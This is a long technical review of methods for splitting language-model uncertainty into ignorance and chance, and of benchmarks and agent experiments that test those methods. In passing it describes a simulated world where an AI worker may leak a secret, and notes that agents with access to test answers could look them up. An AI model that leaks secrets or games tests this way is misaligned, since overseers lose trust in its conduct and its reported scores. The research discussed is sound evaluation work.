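The method treats the examples as data, so it classes disagreement between sets of examples as uncertainty from the data, or aleatoric uncertainty. It attributes the rest to the model and its settings. This has the same difficulty with chance as the clarification method. If a model has learned that a coin is fair, it will predict 50% heads whatever examples it is given, and the formula will count that 1 bit of uncertainty as ignorance.

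Hou and colleagues also varied the examples, as a comparison for their own method. But they kept the labels used for ensembles, calling disagreement between sets of examples epistemic and the average entropy aleatoric, so two papers from the same period gave the same two quantities opposite names.

| What varies | Disagreement | Average entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adapters | Epistemic | Aleatoric |
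| Clarifications, Hou and colleagues | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
| Examples, Ling and colleagues | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
| Examples, comparison method of Hou and colleagues | Epistemic | Aleatoric |

Jayasekera, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning*, treat a shortage of examples as missing knowledge, as the comparison method does. Instead of sampling a posterior, they add questions to the prompt as probes and search for the ones that reduce the entropy most. More data can't take a Bayesian predictor's expected entropy below the part that is due to chance, so the entropy left after the best probe is an upper limit on the aleatoric part, and the entropy it removes is a lower limit on the epistemic part. Both limits depend on the hypothesis that in-context learning works like Bayesian inference. *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context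 Learning for Robust Measure of LLM Prediction Confidence* (2026) also starts from a Bayesian view, but estimates the aleatoric part from the model's internal representations.

### Showing the model its own answers

Yadkori and colleagues proposed a further method in 2024, which Sharma and David (2025), in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, describe and adapt to computer programs. It tests whether seeing one of its own answers changes what the model says next:

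1. Ask the model a question several times and record each answer with its probability.
2. Add one of the answers to the prompt, ask again, and record the new probabilities. Repeat this for the other answers.
3. Group answers that mean the same thing.
4. Compare how often each pair of first and second answers occurs with how often it would occur if the two were independent.

The comparison is the mutual information between the two answers:

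sum over pairs of P(first, second) × log₂ [P(first, second) / (P(first) × P(second))]

The method treats a shift toward an answer already in the prompt as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. Suppose you ask a model which service reads a table, and it answers "billing" half the time and "shipping" half the time. With "billing" already in the prompt, it answers "billing" 80% of the time, and likewise for "shipping". The mutual information between the first answer and the one given after seeing it is 0.278 bits, a sign that the model lacks the information. If you instead ask it to name any service the company runs, both answers are right, so seeing one is no reason to favor it. If the probabilities stay at 50%, the mutual information is zero.

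*Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024) sets up this idea in a small experiment, using a model with about 100 million parameters and made-up questions. Some questions have a fixed answer that was drawn at random once, while others get a new random answer every time. The first bit of each question shows which type it is, and training prompts sometimes include the same question with an answer. The best strategy is to copy that answer if it is fixed and ignore it if it is redrawn.

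An ordinary chatbot has had no such training. It may repeat an earlier answer because text often repeats itself, or it may keep giving a false answer whatever the prompt contains, which also makes the mutual information zero. Both answers come from the model, unlike in the paired training of Johnson and colleagues, so the result isn't tied to the facts.

The estimate is also sensitive to the answers' probabilities. In a worked example, Sharma and David compute a mutual information of 2.18 for a model that wrote three different incorrect programs. That figure is too high. One program has a probability of 99.95%, so the entropy of the first answer is less than 0.01, and the mutual information can't exceed that entropy. The correct value would indicate almost no ignorance, even though all three programs are wrong.

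### Wording and meaning

Language models can express one answer in many ways. If one adapter writes "The capital is Paris" and another writes "It's Paris", their first tokens differ even though the answer is the same. Most of these methods therefore group answers by meaning before computing an entropy. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* instead computes mutual information at each token, which also counts differences in wording.

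Grouping is harder for actions. Lin and colleagues note that whether two actions are equivalent depends on their consequences for the task. In some databases, adding just the word CASCADE to a command that drops a table makes it also delete everything that depends on the table. Conversely, two scripts with hardly a line in common can do the same thing. Sharma and David group programs by their behavior. They use symbolic execution, which follows a program's possible paths without fixing its inputs, to look for an input on which two programs behave differently. If they find none within ten seconds, they assume the programs are equivalent.

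Groups also force a yes-or-no decision about whether two answers mean the same. Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, replace them with degrees of similarity. They give every pair of answers a similarity score, in the simplest case from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, and arrange the scores in a square matrix. They divide the matrix by the number of answers and find its eigenvalues, a set of numbers that summarize its structure. These add up to 1, so they have an entropy like any set of probabilities. For two answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are

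(1 + s) / 2 and (1 − s) / 2

Two unrelated answers have an entropy of 1 bit and two identical answers have 0 bits, the same as with groups. Two answers with a similarity of 0.8 give eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1, so their entropy is 0.469 bits, whereas grouping would give either 0 or 1.

Walha and colleagues then generate several clarifications and several answers to each, as Hou and colleagues do. The total uncertainty is the entropy of all the answers together, the epistemic part is the average entropy of the answers within each clarification, and the aleatoric part is the difference. They prove that a split of this form exists for any concave measure of uncertainty, meaning one for which a mixture of distributions is never less uncertain than those distributions are on average. Their method measures differences in meaning more finely, but it keeps the swapped labels and the assumptions behind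 them.

Generated clarifications can be faulty. Azizi (2026), in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, uses the same split to build sets of plausible answers, and warns that a clarification may not fully resolve the ambiguity. The method counts any remaining ambiguity as epistemic. For factual questions, Azizi's clarifications are rewordings of the question. If the model answers two wordings of a clear question differently, the method counts the disagreement as aleatoric, although the model's lack of knowledge is a more likely cause than anything in the question.

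### Ambiguity that depends on the model

"Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?" has at least two right answers, Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one, but a model may be able to give only one of them. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes world ambiguity, the number of correct answers a question allows, from model ambiguity, the number of those answers a given model can produce. In their tests, larger and more capable models could produce more of the correct answers, but even the strongest fell well short of producing all of them.

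They also define what counts as a valid clarification. It must have exactly one answer, and that answer must be a correct answer to the original question. Two clarifications with the same answer count as the same. If every correct answer has at least one valid clarification, there is then a one-to-one match between answers and classes of clarifications. Their method, CircleClar, uses this match as a test:

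1. Ask the model several times to list all the plausible answers, and pool the results.
2. For each answer, ask the model to write a clarified question that would have this answer.
3. Have the model answer the clarified question several times.
4. Keep the original answer if it comes back more often than any other and often enough to pass a threshold.

The number of surviving answers then guides the choice between answering, asking for clarification and abstaining.

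This work exposes a problem with calling disagreement between clarifications "aleatoric". Hou and colleagues define aleatoric uncertainty as the uncertainty that remains no matter how well the model learns. But a model that has learned only about the 2016 film may give the same answer under every clarification it can generate, so its measured aleatoric uncertainty is zero. If it then learns about the 1967 film, its measured aleatoric uncertainty rises.

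Model ambiguity is useful for predicting what a model will do, but an agent shouldn't rely on it alone. An agent that has noticed only one old customer table will see no need to ask which one to drop, and may drop the wrong table. CircleClar also tests only whether answers are consistent, so a false answer that the model reliably returns to will pass.

### Randomness from the sampler

A language model's answers also vary because the software draws tokens at random from the model's probabilities. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is. At a temperature of 1, the software uses these probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favor the most likely tokens, and at zero (greedy decoding) the software always picks the top one. Hou and colleagues sampled at 0.5. If a one-token answer has a probability of 10% and the alternative has 90%, this temperature lowers the 10% to 1.2%, and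 the entropy falls from 0.469 to 0.095 bits with no change in the model's knowledge.

Ling and colleagues count decoding settings as part of the model, and so as a source of epistemic uncertainty. Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, give them a category of their own. They replace the two-part split with three scores, each obtained by varying one thing and holding the others fixed:

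- **Input ambiguity.** Write five paraphrases of the question and get one greedy answer to each.
- **Knowledge gaps.** Train five adapters from different random starting points and get one greedy answer from each.
- **Decoding randomness.** Ask the same model the same question five times with the chosen sampling method.

In each case, Taparia and colleagues group the answers by meaning and compute the entropy over the groups, weighting each answer by its probability. They present the three scores as a diagnostic tool. A high score for input ambiguity suggests asking a clarifying question, one for a knowledge gap suggests looking something up, and one for decoding randomness suggests changing the sampling settings. The scores don't add up to a total. For instance, an ambiguous question can also raise decoding randomness, because the model spreads its probability over several readings.

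Separate names for these sources are useful, but the scores don't quite measure the sources they are named after. The paraphrases are meant to preserve the question's meaning, so they preserve its ambiguity too. A model that reads "the old customer table" as customers_old in all five versions gets an input-ambiguity score of zero. Greedy answers also exaggerate small differences. If one adapter estimates the risk of harm at 49% and another at 51%, their greedy answers are "no harm" and "harm", which counts as complete disagreement.

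An agent that predicts outcomes can avoid some sampling noise by reading the model's probabilities directly. This noise comes from the software and does not add to the risk that dropping a table will break a service.

### Calling everything reducible epistemic

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, keep two categories but stop tying "epistemic" to the weights. In their proposal, epistemic uncertainty is whatever an experiment could reduce, where an experiment can be any new information C, such as a user's clarification, a retrieved document or a set of examples:

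epistemic uncertainty with respect to C = entropy of the answer now − average entropy once C is in the prompt

The idea goes back to Lindley's and DeGroot's work on the information in an experiment. Under it, disagreement has the same name whatever we vary. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues object that Hou and colleagues call ambiguity aleatoric, which by definition means irreducible, but also suggest reducing it by asking the user. They similarly object that Ling and colleagues use "epistemic" for the part of the uncertainty that remains whichever examples the model sees. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call uncertainty "effectively" aleatoric, relative to a stated list of sources, if the known experiments can't reduce it.

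With this definition, a single checkpoint can have epistemic uncertainty, so nobody has to train an ensemble. In the ignorance version of the database example, let C be the result of a search that finds 80% of the services still reading a table. If the model updates correctly, the search removes, in expectation, about 0.33 of its 0.469 bits of uncertainty.

The paper presents an idealized case in which the contributions of independent sources add up to their joint contribution. In the example of the old customer table, the adapter and the user's meaning are independent and separately account for 0.029 and 0.531 bits. Together they account for 0.639 bits, which is more than the sum of 0.560. Adding up separate contributions can therefore understate how much uncertainty is reducible.

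The paper also suggests choosing the clarification that lowers the entropy most. This favors the reading the model is most certain about, which may not be the one the user meant. An agent should instead ask the question with the largest expected reduction in entropy and let the user answer.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that somebody has to think of the sources in advance. If the only check that could reduce an uncertainty is overlooked, that uncertainty will count as effectively aleatoric.

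### What is left of the charge

The formula has a definite meaning once we specify what varies. It gives the average amount by which the entropy of the model's prediction would fall if somebody revealed the value of the varied quantity. The objection that the decomposition is ill-posed therefore doesn't apply to a fully specified calculation, even for one fixed set of weights.

A full specification must name the varied quantity and give a probability for each of its values, because the calculation depends on those probabilities. In the example above, the user was equally likely to mean either table. If the user instead means customers_old nine times in ten, the overall risk falls to 18%, and the disagreement between clarifications falls from 0.531 to 0.211 bits. In the method of Hou and colleagues, these probabilities come from the language model that writes the clarifications, which may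 have no information about this user's habits. The specification must also define which answers count as the same and give the model's sampling settings.

The criticism is right only about the labels. A language model's prediction has no single amount of epistemic uncertainty, because 0.029 and 0.531 bits are both correct answers to different questions about the same request. The average entropy is the uncertainty that the varied quantity doesn't explain. It can come from chance or from a missing fact that nobody thought to vary, so neither "aleatoric" nor "epistemic" is a safe name for it.

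It makes sense for an agent to vary the quantities it can find out. Varying the adapters suggests how much further training might help, which matters to developers but not to an agent in the middle of a task. Varying the clarifications estimates the benefit of asking the user, and varying the possible search results estimates the benefit of a search, though both estimates come from the model's own predictions of what it would learn.

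## How well do the estimates for language models hold up in tests?

Researchers need cases where they know the source of the uncertainty to check an estimate of ignorance or chance. Most question-answering tests are poorly suited to this because each question has one accepted answer. All of a model's uncertainty about that answer is ignorance, so a method that can't tell ignorance from chance can still score well.

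### Questions with several right answers

Someone with type 1 diabetes lacks one particular hormone, insulin, but doctors treat type 2 diabetes with several different drugs. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, tested how well uncertainty estimates work on questions of the second type. They define a model's epistemic uncertainty as the gap between the true probabilities of the answers and the model's predictions:

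epistemic = sum over answers of true probability × log₂ (true probability / predicted probability)

The aleatoric part is the entropy of the true probabilities. The epistemic part here is an actual error, and only someone who knows the true probabilities can compute it.

Suppose an agent predicts a 10% risk of harm from dropping a table. The gap between this prediction and the true risk is zero in the chance version of the database example, where the true risk is 10%. In the ignorance version, the true risk for any one table is either 100%, a gap of 3.32 bits, or 0%, a gap of 0.15 bits. Tomov and colleagues prove that no formula using only the prediction can recover the size of this gap, however many possible answers there are.

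They also explain why the usual estimates work when there is only one right answer. A model that spreads its probability widely puts little of it on the right answer, so high entropy guarantees a large gap. Low entropy makes a small gap likely, as long as the model's high-probability answers are usually right. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the averaged prediction, so a high value also guarantees a large gap. These guarantees fail when several answers are right. If three models each give a different drug a probability of 1, and the three drugs are equally likely, mutual information is as high as it can be for three models, but their averaged prediction is exactly right.

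Tomov and colleagues estimated the true probability of each answer by counting how often English Wikipedia mentions it together with the question's keywords. For the name of a princess in *Frozen*, they counted 188 mentions of Elsa and 91 of Anna, which gives probabilities of 67% and 33%. They did this for 468 questions in the MAQA\* dataset and 2,553 in AmbigQA\*. *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) reuses both datasets and justifies such counts as a measure of ambiguity that doesn't depend on any model.

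The table gives the probability that a method correctly ranks two questions by the size of the gap, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The ranges cover six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. TriviaQA is a standard set of questions with one accepted answer each.

| Method | TriviaQA | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entropy over answers grouped by meaning | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
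| Showing the model its own answers | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Mutual information in an ensemble of three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Linear probe on internal activations | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |

Mutual information, the entropy formula's measure of ignorance, was useless on MAQA\*. The second method did little better, although it was designed for questions with several answers. On the most ambiguous questions, many methods ranked the gaps in the wrong order more than half the time.

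The experiment's weak point is that it derives the true probabilities from how often Wikipedia mentions each answer. A model that gives "Elsa" a probability of 99% and "Anna" 1% will never name a wrong princess, but it is assigned 1.29 bits of epistemic uncertainty because Wikipedia mentions Anna fairly often. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models would converge on these frequencies with unlimited data. The proofs don't depend on the counts, though. Predictions about actions also avoid this problem, because their true probabilities are those of real outcomes.

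### The same question in three versions

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) varies the source of uncertainty while keeping the subject matter fixed. Its dataset has 539 questions, each written in three versions. The first version has a single right answer, so only a lack of knowledge can make the model uncertain. The second accepts any of several answers, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third omits so much context that nobody could answer it without asking for clarification. GPT-5 drafted the versions, and human annotators checked every question.

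The researchers tried 16 uncertainty scores on five models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B. They measured how well each score identified wrong answers, using the prediction rejection ratio. This ratio is 1 if rejecting the most uncertain answers first works as well as knowing which ones are wrong, and 0 if it works no better than rejecting answers at random. The averages over the five models for four of the scores were:

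| Score | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with ambiguous questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of the answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Entropy over meanings | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Semantic density (probability and similarity combined) | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 |
| Confidence the model states in words | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

All 16 averages fell both on questions with several right answers and on ambiguous questions, but for opposite reasons. Having several right answers inflates the uncertainty scores. A model that can give four equally good answers may assign each a probability of 25%, which produces the same score as guessing among four answers when only one is right. Ambiguous questions lower the scores, because the models nearly always picked one reading and answered it consistently instead of asking what the user meant. An agent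 that trusted these scores might look up something it could already answer, and might act confidently on a request it should have asked the user to clarify.

Despite the general decline, 4 of the 16 scores for one of the smaller models and 7 for another did slightly better on questions with several answers. A more limited test of two reasoning models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, also found a general decline. Some of the drop on ambiguous questions comes from the marking, which counts any direct answer as wrong, even one that happens to be correct.

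These results are less bleak than those of Tomov and colleagues, although both studies started from the same collection of questions and shared three models. The results probably differ because the studies measured different things. A model that always answers "Elsa" gets full marks in *Why Don't You Know?* but has a large error when compared with Wikipedia's frequencies. The scores can therefore be somewhat useful for predicting mistakes even where they are almost useless for estimating how far the model's probabilities are from the truth.

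### Adding information about ambiguity

If ambiguity distorts uncertainty scores, a system that detects ambiguity should be able to correct them. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) trained small networks to predict from uncertainty scores whether a model's answer was wrong. In one design, they trained one network for ambiguous questions and another for clear ones. A separate classifier estimated how ambiguous each question was, and this estimate set the weight given to each network.

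With the model Qwen3-14B and entropy over meanings as the only score, this raised the prediction rejection ratio from 0.641 to 0.759 on TriviaQA and from 0.421 to 0.513 on AmbigQA, a dataset in which people have labeled the ambiguous questions.

But the classifier was poor at detecting ambiguity. Given one ambiguous and one clear question, it ranked them correctly only 61 to 73% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. When the researchers replaced its estimates with the datasets' own ambiguity labels, the ratio reached only 0.471 on AmbigQA and 0.673 on TriviaQA. If the estimates had helped because they captured ambiguity, the labels should have helped at least as much.

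Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a graded estimate contains more information than a yes-or-no label. Alternatively, the classifier may have passed on information about errors in general, since it could draw on the model's internal activations and on patterns among its answers. That would also explain why the ratio on AmbigQA rose only from 0.555 to 0.571 when the error predictor already had all six of the study's uncertainty scores. The researchers also chose their settings using the same AmbigQA and TriviaQA questions as in the reported results, so the gains may be somewhat too high.

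The study therefore gives good evidence that extra signals improve error prediction, but weaker evidence that separating ambiguity from ignorance is the reason.

### Coins, dice and cards

The true probabilities in games of chance are known, so researchers don't have to estimate them. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) gave GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat ten tasks such as flipping a coin, rolling a die and picking a card. They recorded the probability each model assigned to its answer, averaged over five runs.

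Both models answered "heads" every time, with a probability of almost 100%. Telling them that the coin was fair lowered this only to about 99.9%. For a fair die, GPT-4.1 always rolled a 4 and gave it a probability of 92%, although the correct figure is 17%. DeepSeek-Chat gave the seven of hearts a probability of 99% when the prompt asked for a random card. Yet both models could explain the correct odds in words.

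So the models had the relevant knowledge. The probability a model gives the word "heads" measures how likely it is to write that word, which can differ from its estimate of how likely the coin is to land heads. Tomov and colleagues' measure assigns nearly 4 bits of epistemic uncertainty about a fair coin to a model that gives heads 99.9% and tails 0.1%, even if the model can state that the odds are even.

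This is a problem for agents that estimate risks by sampling. If a world model writes out the result of a command a hundred times and always writes the most typical result, the agent will conclude that nothing else can happen. Asking the model for a probability would have worked better for these coins and dice. But the experiment used only ten familiar tasks, and asking a model to flip a coin isn't quite the same as asking it to predict a coin toss. The experiment also tested only whether the models represent chance correctly, not whether they can distinguish chance from ignorance.

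### Text cases with exact probabilities

In *ProbabilityBench*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) built more realistic cases that still have exact probabilities. They wrote the rules of three small simulated worlds, about peer review, credit risk and an AI worker that may be leaking a secret. Each case is a memo that reveals only some of the facts behind the outcome. Because the researchers know the rules, they can compute the exact probability of the outcome by summing over all the hidden states that fit the memo.

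In the leak world, the secret is a single letter. Half the time, the worker hides it at a fixed position in a 16-letter file identifier whose other letters are random. An auditor sees the identifier and knows that the secret is one of m letters. If the letter at that position is one of the m, Bayes' theorem gives

probability of a leak = (1/m) / (1/m + 1/26) = 26 / (26 + m)

This is 76.5% if the auditor has narrowed the secret down to eight letters, and 96.3% if the auditor knows it. It never reaches 100%, because a random letter can match the secret by chance.

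Dai and colleagues tested eight generative language models and eight "decision models", such as Jev. Each model got 25 example memos with their outcomes and then gave probabilities for new memos. On average, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the true probabilities in peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 came closest in the other two worlds. More examples didn't always help. Going from no examples to 50 reduced Jev's average error in peer review from 0.248 to 0.203 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) but raised GPT-5.6 Luna's from 0.199 to 0.411.

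Exact probabilities also let researchers test the measurement methods. Dai and colleagues tried standard methods for estimating the lowest error rate any predictor could reach with the available information. In peer review and credit risk, these estimates were often too high even with 4,000 examples, so anyone relying on them would attribute to chance some errors that were due to ignorance. A common measure of miscalibration within subgroups showed an error even for the true probabilities, purely because of sampling noise.

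The benchmark also tested training on repeated outcomes. With only a few outcomes per case, a predictor could match the observed fractions well and still be far from the distribution of true probabilities. This mismatch shrank as the number of outcomes per case grew, as the theory of higher-order calibration implies.

ProbabilityBench scores a single probability for each case and doesn't ask models to split their uncertainty, but its rules would let a tester check such a split. With eight possible letters, the uncertainty about the leak is 0.79 bits. Learning the exact secret would reduce it to 0.18 bits on average, so 0.61 bits are ignorance that this one fact would remove. A tester could ask a model to estimate this reduction and check the answer. In the other two worlds, the designers can raise the error rate either by hiding more facts or by strengthening a random adjustment that never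 appears in the memo.

### Signals inside the model

In 2024, *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* tested whether the source of a model's uncertainty can be identified from its activations, using a larger model's predictions as a stand-in for the truth. After "Vänern is the largest lake in", a small model may spread its probability over several words, but a larger one will give "Sweden" a high probability. After "Vänern is", both should spread their probability widely, since many continuations are possible.

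The main experiment worked like this:

1. Run the small model, LLaMA 7B, on Wikipedia articles that were too new to be in its training data, and keep the tokens for which its prediction has an entropy of 2 to 3 bits.
2. Run the larger model, with 30 or 65 billion parameters, on the same text.
3. Label a token "epistemic" if the larger model's entropy is close to zero and "aleatoric" if it is also between 2 and 3 bits. Discard the rest.
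4. Train a linear probe, a simple weighted sum of the small model's activations, to predict the label.

The researchers balanced the two groups and matched them on the preceding token, so that the probe couldn't succeed by learning, for instance, that almost anything can follow a period. Given one token of each kind, the probe ranked them correctly 93 or 94% of the time, depending on the larger model. Ranking them by the small model's entropy alone was correct 54% of the time. Probes trained on Wikipedia were correct 79 to 82% of the time on computer code and 88% of the time on text from a question-and-answer site.

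The task was easier than a real one because it left out the tokens in between. Including them lowered the probe's accuracy with the 65-billion-parameter model from the high 80s to about 75%.

A more serious weakness is that the method counts anything the larger model hasn't learned as chance, so it labels a fact that neither model has learned "aleatoric". The researchers acknowledge this and describe the "aleatoric" group as a catch-all. The method can also make the opposite error, using the label "epistemic" when the larger model has memorized a passage that could have continued in many ways. The researchers tried to build a set of questions with better labels, using facts from the database Wikidata, but they couldn't make it varied enough and had trouble getting the models to respond as intended.

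Another method shows the small model its own guesses and needs no larger model once it is in use. It ranked pairs correctly 68 to 71% of the time with LLaMA 7B, but was barely better than chance with the Pythia models.

Later studies that used related probes found weaker signals. The linear probes of Tomov and colleagues scored only 56 to 65% on questions with several right answers. Their task was harder, because they had to rank the size of the model's error using activations from before it began to answer. Staliūnaitė and colleagues used activations of Llama 3.1 8B to predict which AmbigQA questions people consider ambiguous. This method ranked pairs of questions correctly 71 to 73% of the time, compared with only 54 or 55% for each of six uncertainty scores. On TriviaQA, where a language model had supplied the ambiguity labels, the activations did no better than the scores.

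These studies suggest that activations contain information about the source of uncertainty that the usual scores miss. But the 93 to 94% figure measures how well a probe predicts a larger model's confidence, and a larger model would also lack information about whether a service reads a particular company's table.

Researchers also use "unknowable" in different ways. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) uses it for questions about nonexistent people, fictional diseases and future events. A detector that recognizes invented people may not help with random outcomes.

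### Diagnosing the cause from ten answers

A simpler approach is to read a model's conflicting answers and work out why they conflict. When asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, a model sometimes answered Robert Borden and sometimes Arthur Meighen, and mentioned that the office changed hands in July. The model evidently had the relevant information, and its answers conflicted because "in 1920" is ambiguous.

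In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, Nan, He and colleagues (2025) collected ten answers from a model to each question, kept the questions with the most disagreement, and had another model, o1-mini, attribute the disagreement to ambiguity, a knowledge gap or both. To check these diagnoses, they clarified every question and measured how much the disagreement fell. For Llama 3 8B's answers to AmbigQA questions, it fell by 37% where the diagnosis was ambiguity, 28% where it was both and 24% where it was a knowledge gap.

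The reductions follow the expected order, but the differences between them are modest. With GPT-3.5 on a set of science questions, they ranged only from 28% to 24%. Some reduction would probably occur even without clarification, because questions chosen for unusually high disagreement tend to show less in a second sample.

In a separate test on physics and chemistry questions, o1-mini named the missing knowledge and a web search supplied it. GPT-4o's accuracy on its most uncertain physics questions rose from 30% to 72%. This shows that searching helps, but not that the diagnosis identified the right questions to search for. To show that, Nan and colleagues would have to try both clarification and searching on questions diagnosed as ambiguous and on those diagnosed as knowledge gaps, and find that clarification helps more with the ambiguous questions and searching helps more with the knowledge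 gaps. They acknowledge that they have no true labels for the source of uncertainty.

The method also has no category for chance. If a failure is random and ten predictions of it conflict, the second model has to attribute the conflict to either the question or a lack of knowledge, and the agent may then ask a question or run a search that can't help.

### A test for the consequences of actions

A convincing test for agents would keep the overall risk the same and vary only its source. The database example provides three such cases, each with a 10% risk of harm. A perfect check would remove 0.469 bits of uncertainty if a hidden service may read the table, 0.108 bits if the connection either works reliably or fails one time in five, and none if the connection fails at random one time in ten.

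The agent would state the risk and estimate how much each available check would reduce its uncertainty. A method that uses only the stated risk would fail. The test should also include imperfect checks to catch agents that assume every search is perfect.

The designers would have to prevent the agent from guessing the answer from the topic. If every hidden fact concerns a service and every random event concerns a connection, the agent can pass by recognizing those words. Some connections should therefore fail because of a full disk that the agent could inspect, and some services should choose at random which table to read. Matched versions of the same task, like the triplets in *Why Don't You Know?*, would make this easier.

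Each test should also use a newly generated system, so that no model can have learned the hidden facts in training. The models would then share the same ignorance, which ensembles and comparisons with larger models tend to miss.

Scoring should use the true probabilities wherever possible, because scoring against a single outcome can reward a lucky guess or a leaked answer. In ProbabilityBench, agents with access to the test answers could reach perfect accuracy by looking them up. When Dai and colleagues scored the same predictions against the true probabilities, the agents' average accuracy was below the best that the visible information allowed.

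Real software has no exact probabilities, but developers can approximate them by restoring a sandbox and repeating an action with fresh random numbers. If an action has a 10% risk, a hundred repeats typically give an estimate within about 3 percentage points of the truth. That is accurate enough to distinguish a random failure from a hidden fact that makes harm certain or impossible, but not to measure very rare harms.

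## What have experiments with acting agents shown?

An agent that gets separate estimates of ignorance and chance may do better simply because it has more information. To show that the separation itself helps, an experiment has to compare that agent with one that gets an equally good single estimate and the same instructions. Few experiments with acting agents do this, but some clearly show what happens when an agent mistakes chance for ignorance.

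### The noisy TV

Researchers sometimes reward an agent whenever its world model predicts badly, so that it will explore before anyone has told it what to look for. The reward is meant to lead the agent to things it could learn, but it doesn't do this when the prediction errors come from chance.

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda and colleagues (2018) tested a well-known thought experiment by adding a TV to a simulated maze that contained a reward, along with an action that switched the TV to a random channel. The agent could never predict the next channel, so changing channels kept earning it rewards for curiosity. The TV slowed learning drastically, although some agents eventually learned to reach the maze's reward consistently. The researchers ran the same agents with and without the TV, so the experiment isolates the harm that chance does to curiosity-driven exploration.

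They add that the environment need not be truly random for this to happen. The errors will also persist, and the agent will get stuck in the same way, if the learning algorithm is poor, the model class is too simple or the agent can't see some relevant fact.

A remedy from the early 1990s is to reward the agent for improvement in its predictions instead of for errors. A test environment in *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) makes the difference easy to see. It is a grid of 900 cells, each of which shows the agent a pattern of 200 pixels. In the left half, a cell's pattern never changes. In the right half, every visit produces a new random pattern, and the best an agent can do is predict 0.5 for each pixel, which is either 0 or 1. Its error, measured as a distance, then stays at

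√(200 × 0.5²) ≈ 7.07

Suppose a cell on the left gives prediction errors of 7, 3 and 1 on three successive visits, while noise keeps the error on the right at about 7. An agent rewarded for its error will end up on the right. An agent rewarded for the drop in error gets 4 and then 2 on the left, and nothing on average on the right. *Curiosity-Critic* scores exploration methods only by how well the world model predicts the left half, so the time an agent spends on noise counts against it.

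*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) also rewards learning progress. However, measuring this progress tends to take a lot of computation, and an agent may abandon something it can learn only slowly.

*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (Mavor-Parker et al., 2021) describes other attempts. In one, the agent predicted only the features of its surroundings that its actions affect. This keeps the agent from being distracted by a TV that changes by itself, but not by one the agent controls with a remote. The paper's own method estimates how much of the prediction error is due to chance and subtracts that part from the reward, which is the most direct use of the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

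Random network distillation estimates how unfamiliar an observation is without predicting the future. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), a fixed network with random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce them. The fixed network always gives the same output for the same observation, so the second network's error comes mainly from unfamiliarity. However, a TV that shows a completely new pattern every time will always look unfamiliar. *Curiosity-Critic* therefore tests the method both with the pixels and with the agent's position as input.

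All these methods help an agent decide where to collect training data. The experiments don't show that an agent facing a single risky action would choose better with separate estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

### Tree search with random failures

Many planning systems for language models assume that an action always has the same result. *PlanU* (Deng, Deng and colleagues, 2025) shows how this assumption can lead to the worse choice between two stocks. Stock A always earns 0.9. Stock B earns 1 with a probability of 60% and nothing otherwise, so its expected profit is 0.6. A planner called RAP samples several predictions from its world model and keeps only the most frequent one. It therefore values stock B at 1 and buys it. Adding an instruction to consider uncertainty to RAP's prompt didn't fix this.

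PlanU is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, a method that grows a tree of possible futures and spends most of its effort on the promising branches. It works as follows:

1. In each situation, pick the action with the highest score, carry it out and see what follows. The same action can lead to several different situations, each with its own branch.
2. On reaching a new situation, list the available actions. Each one's starting value is the probability that the language model gives to the text of that action.
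3. Continue until the task ends or the search reaches its depth limit.
4. Pass the rewards back up the branch. For each action, the search stores a set of quantiles, such as the 10th and 90th percentiles of the total reward that followed it, and adjusts these.

The score for an action is

average reward + constant × unfamiliarity of the situation / number of times tried

The unfamiliarity comes from random network distillation, applied to a numerical summary of the situation's description.

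Deng and colleagues tested PlanU on tasks with random failures added. In Blocksworld, where the agent stacks blocks, each action failed 20% of the time and left the blocks where they were. The table gives success rates with Llama 3.1 8B, grouped by the minimum number of steps a task needs. RAP-D is a version of RAP that learns a distribution over rewards, and RAP-E is one that accounts for epistemic uncertainty.

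| Method | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps | 8 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RAP | 94.6% | 55.3% | 25.5% | 17.5% |
| RAP-D | 97.3% | 75.0% | 42.8% | 7.0% |
| RAP-E | 94.6% | 76.3% | 41.4% | 14.0% |
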